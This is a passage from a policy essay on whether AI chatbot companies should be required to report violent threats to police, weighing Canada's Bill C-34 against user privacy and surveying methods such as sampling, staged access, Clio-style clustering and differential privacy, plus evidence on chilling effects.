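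Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, doubts the comparison with email because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Unlike an email service, a chatbot answers messages and may encourage the writer, so its maker arguably has a greater responsibility to the people the writer might hurt. OpenAI's staff had also already read Van Rootselaar's messages. A duty to report what reviewers have already judged credible would not, by itself, expose anyone else's conversations. It would take the final decision to report away from a company that may be thinking of its reputation.

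A duty to report changes how companies review conversations. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that companies would err on the side of caution and refer many ambiguous cases to police. A company penalized only for threats it knew about might also choose to read fewer conversations. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that reporting works only once harm is close, and would put more emphasis on chatbot design.

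Geist's case is very strong against a duty to search, but weaker against a narrow duty to report threats that trained staff have read and found credible and serious, because most of the privacy loss has already happened by then. Bill C-34 as introduced comes fairly close to this middle position. It includes published criteria and guidelines on reporting, and it imposes no general duty to search. But its "suspect" and "risk" wording could still produce far more referrals than a narrow duty would.

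### Ways to expose fewer people

Sampling is the simplest way to read fewer conversations. A provider that scanned 1% of the hypothetical archive would expect to find about five of the 500 threats. That may be enough for a rough estimate of how common threats are, but the sample would almost certainly miss any particular attacker.

Staged access lets a reviewer see more of a user's data only as the grounds for concern grow. The reviewer might start with a short excerpt, ask for the whole conversation if the excerpt looks serious, and need a colleague's approval to see the user's name. This protects the privacy of most people a classifier flags by mistake. However, it slows down urgent cases, and an excerpt can make a conversation look more or less serious than it is. For example, a reviewer might see a line about killing a teacher without the three chapters of fiction around it, or a question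 about opening hours without the threats that make it alarming.

If the provider deletes every identifier, nobody can connect a new account with an earlier ban, as OpenAI needed to do for Van Rootselaar. The provider can instead replace names with stable codes, so a reviewer can see that two accounts belong to the same person without learning who that person is. These codes help only if the provider had already linked the accounts, and anyone with the key can reverse them.

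Clio, the Anthropic tool that found errors in the company's classifiers, protects individuals' privacy by reporting on groups. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private details. The method is good at finding coordinated abuse, and once exposed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam.

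A tool that reports only clusters above a minimum size can miss lone attackers. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and eight future attackers share an unusual way of writing about their plans. If the tool puts them in their own cluster, it drops the cluster for being too small. If it groups them with 100,000 harmless people who write about violence, the cluster's description will reflect the harmless people. Lowering the minimum to five would reveal the eight, but it would also reveal every other group of five people who share a rare illness or a family secret.

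Differential privacy makes the same conflict exact. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing:

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

A provider can use differential privacy to publish the number of users who show a given sign. It adds random noise to the count, with a typical size of about 1 ÷ ε. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values protect people more. At ε = 1, if the true count is 200, the published number will be within about three of it 95% of the time. This is excellent accuracy for measuring base rates, so it is hard to blame privacy for the lack of such figures from providers.

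But at ε = 1, one particular attacker's presence in the archive can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The invented warning sign was 800 times as common among attackers as among other people. For a published result to be equally strong evidence about one user, ε would have to be about 6.7, which is a weak privacy guarantee. A better algorithm can't avoid this limit, because the guarantee itself requires hiding whether any one person is in the archive.

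Re-auditing a single case conflicts less with privacy, because the police have already named the attacker and the provider has a specific reason to open that account. The provider can then use counts with added noise to estimate how common the same signs are among other users. Old flags and complaints from people in danger are also specific reasons to open an account. Searching for unknown people who resemble the attacker still conflicts with privacy, because someone has to open individual conversations to find them, and most of those conversations will be harmless.

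### Whether people say less when they know someone may be reading

Monitoring can suppress some of the signals it is meant to catch if people hold back because they expect their chats to be read. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would lead to self-censorship and expose chats to police review, but this is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

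There seems to be little direct evidence from current chatbots on whether people disclose less when a human might read the conversation. The closest experiment is from 2014, when Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed sadness more openly. This suggests that people would tell a chatbot less if they thought a human might read what they said. However, the participants were in a laboratory, and a review that might happen months later could feel quite different from a live observer.

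There is similar evidence from elsewhere on the internet. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. The study counted page views, not individual readers, so it can't show who stopped reading. News coverage may also have changed what people wanted to look up.

Not everyone holds back when their conversations may be reviewed. Van Rootselaar kept discussing violence with ChatGPT after her ban. She may have been unusual, but if mostly frightened or ashamed people hold back while determined people carry on, monitoring would lose signals from the wrong group.

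Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. If fear of a police visit kept one in 20 of them from disclosing these thoughts, 60,000 people a week would miss whatever help ChatGPT might have offered. One in 20 is a guess, but OpenAI could measure the real share by comparing how often Canadian users disclosed such thoughts before and after the Tumbler Ridge coverage in February 2026, and checking the change against countries where the story got less attention. It would need only totals, with noise added, so nobody would have to read a conversation.
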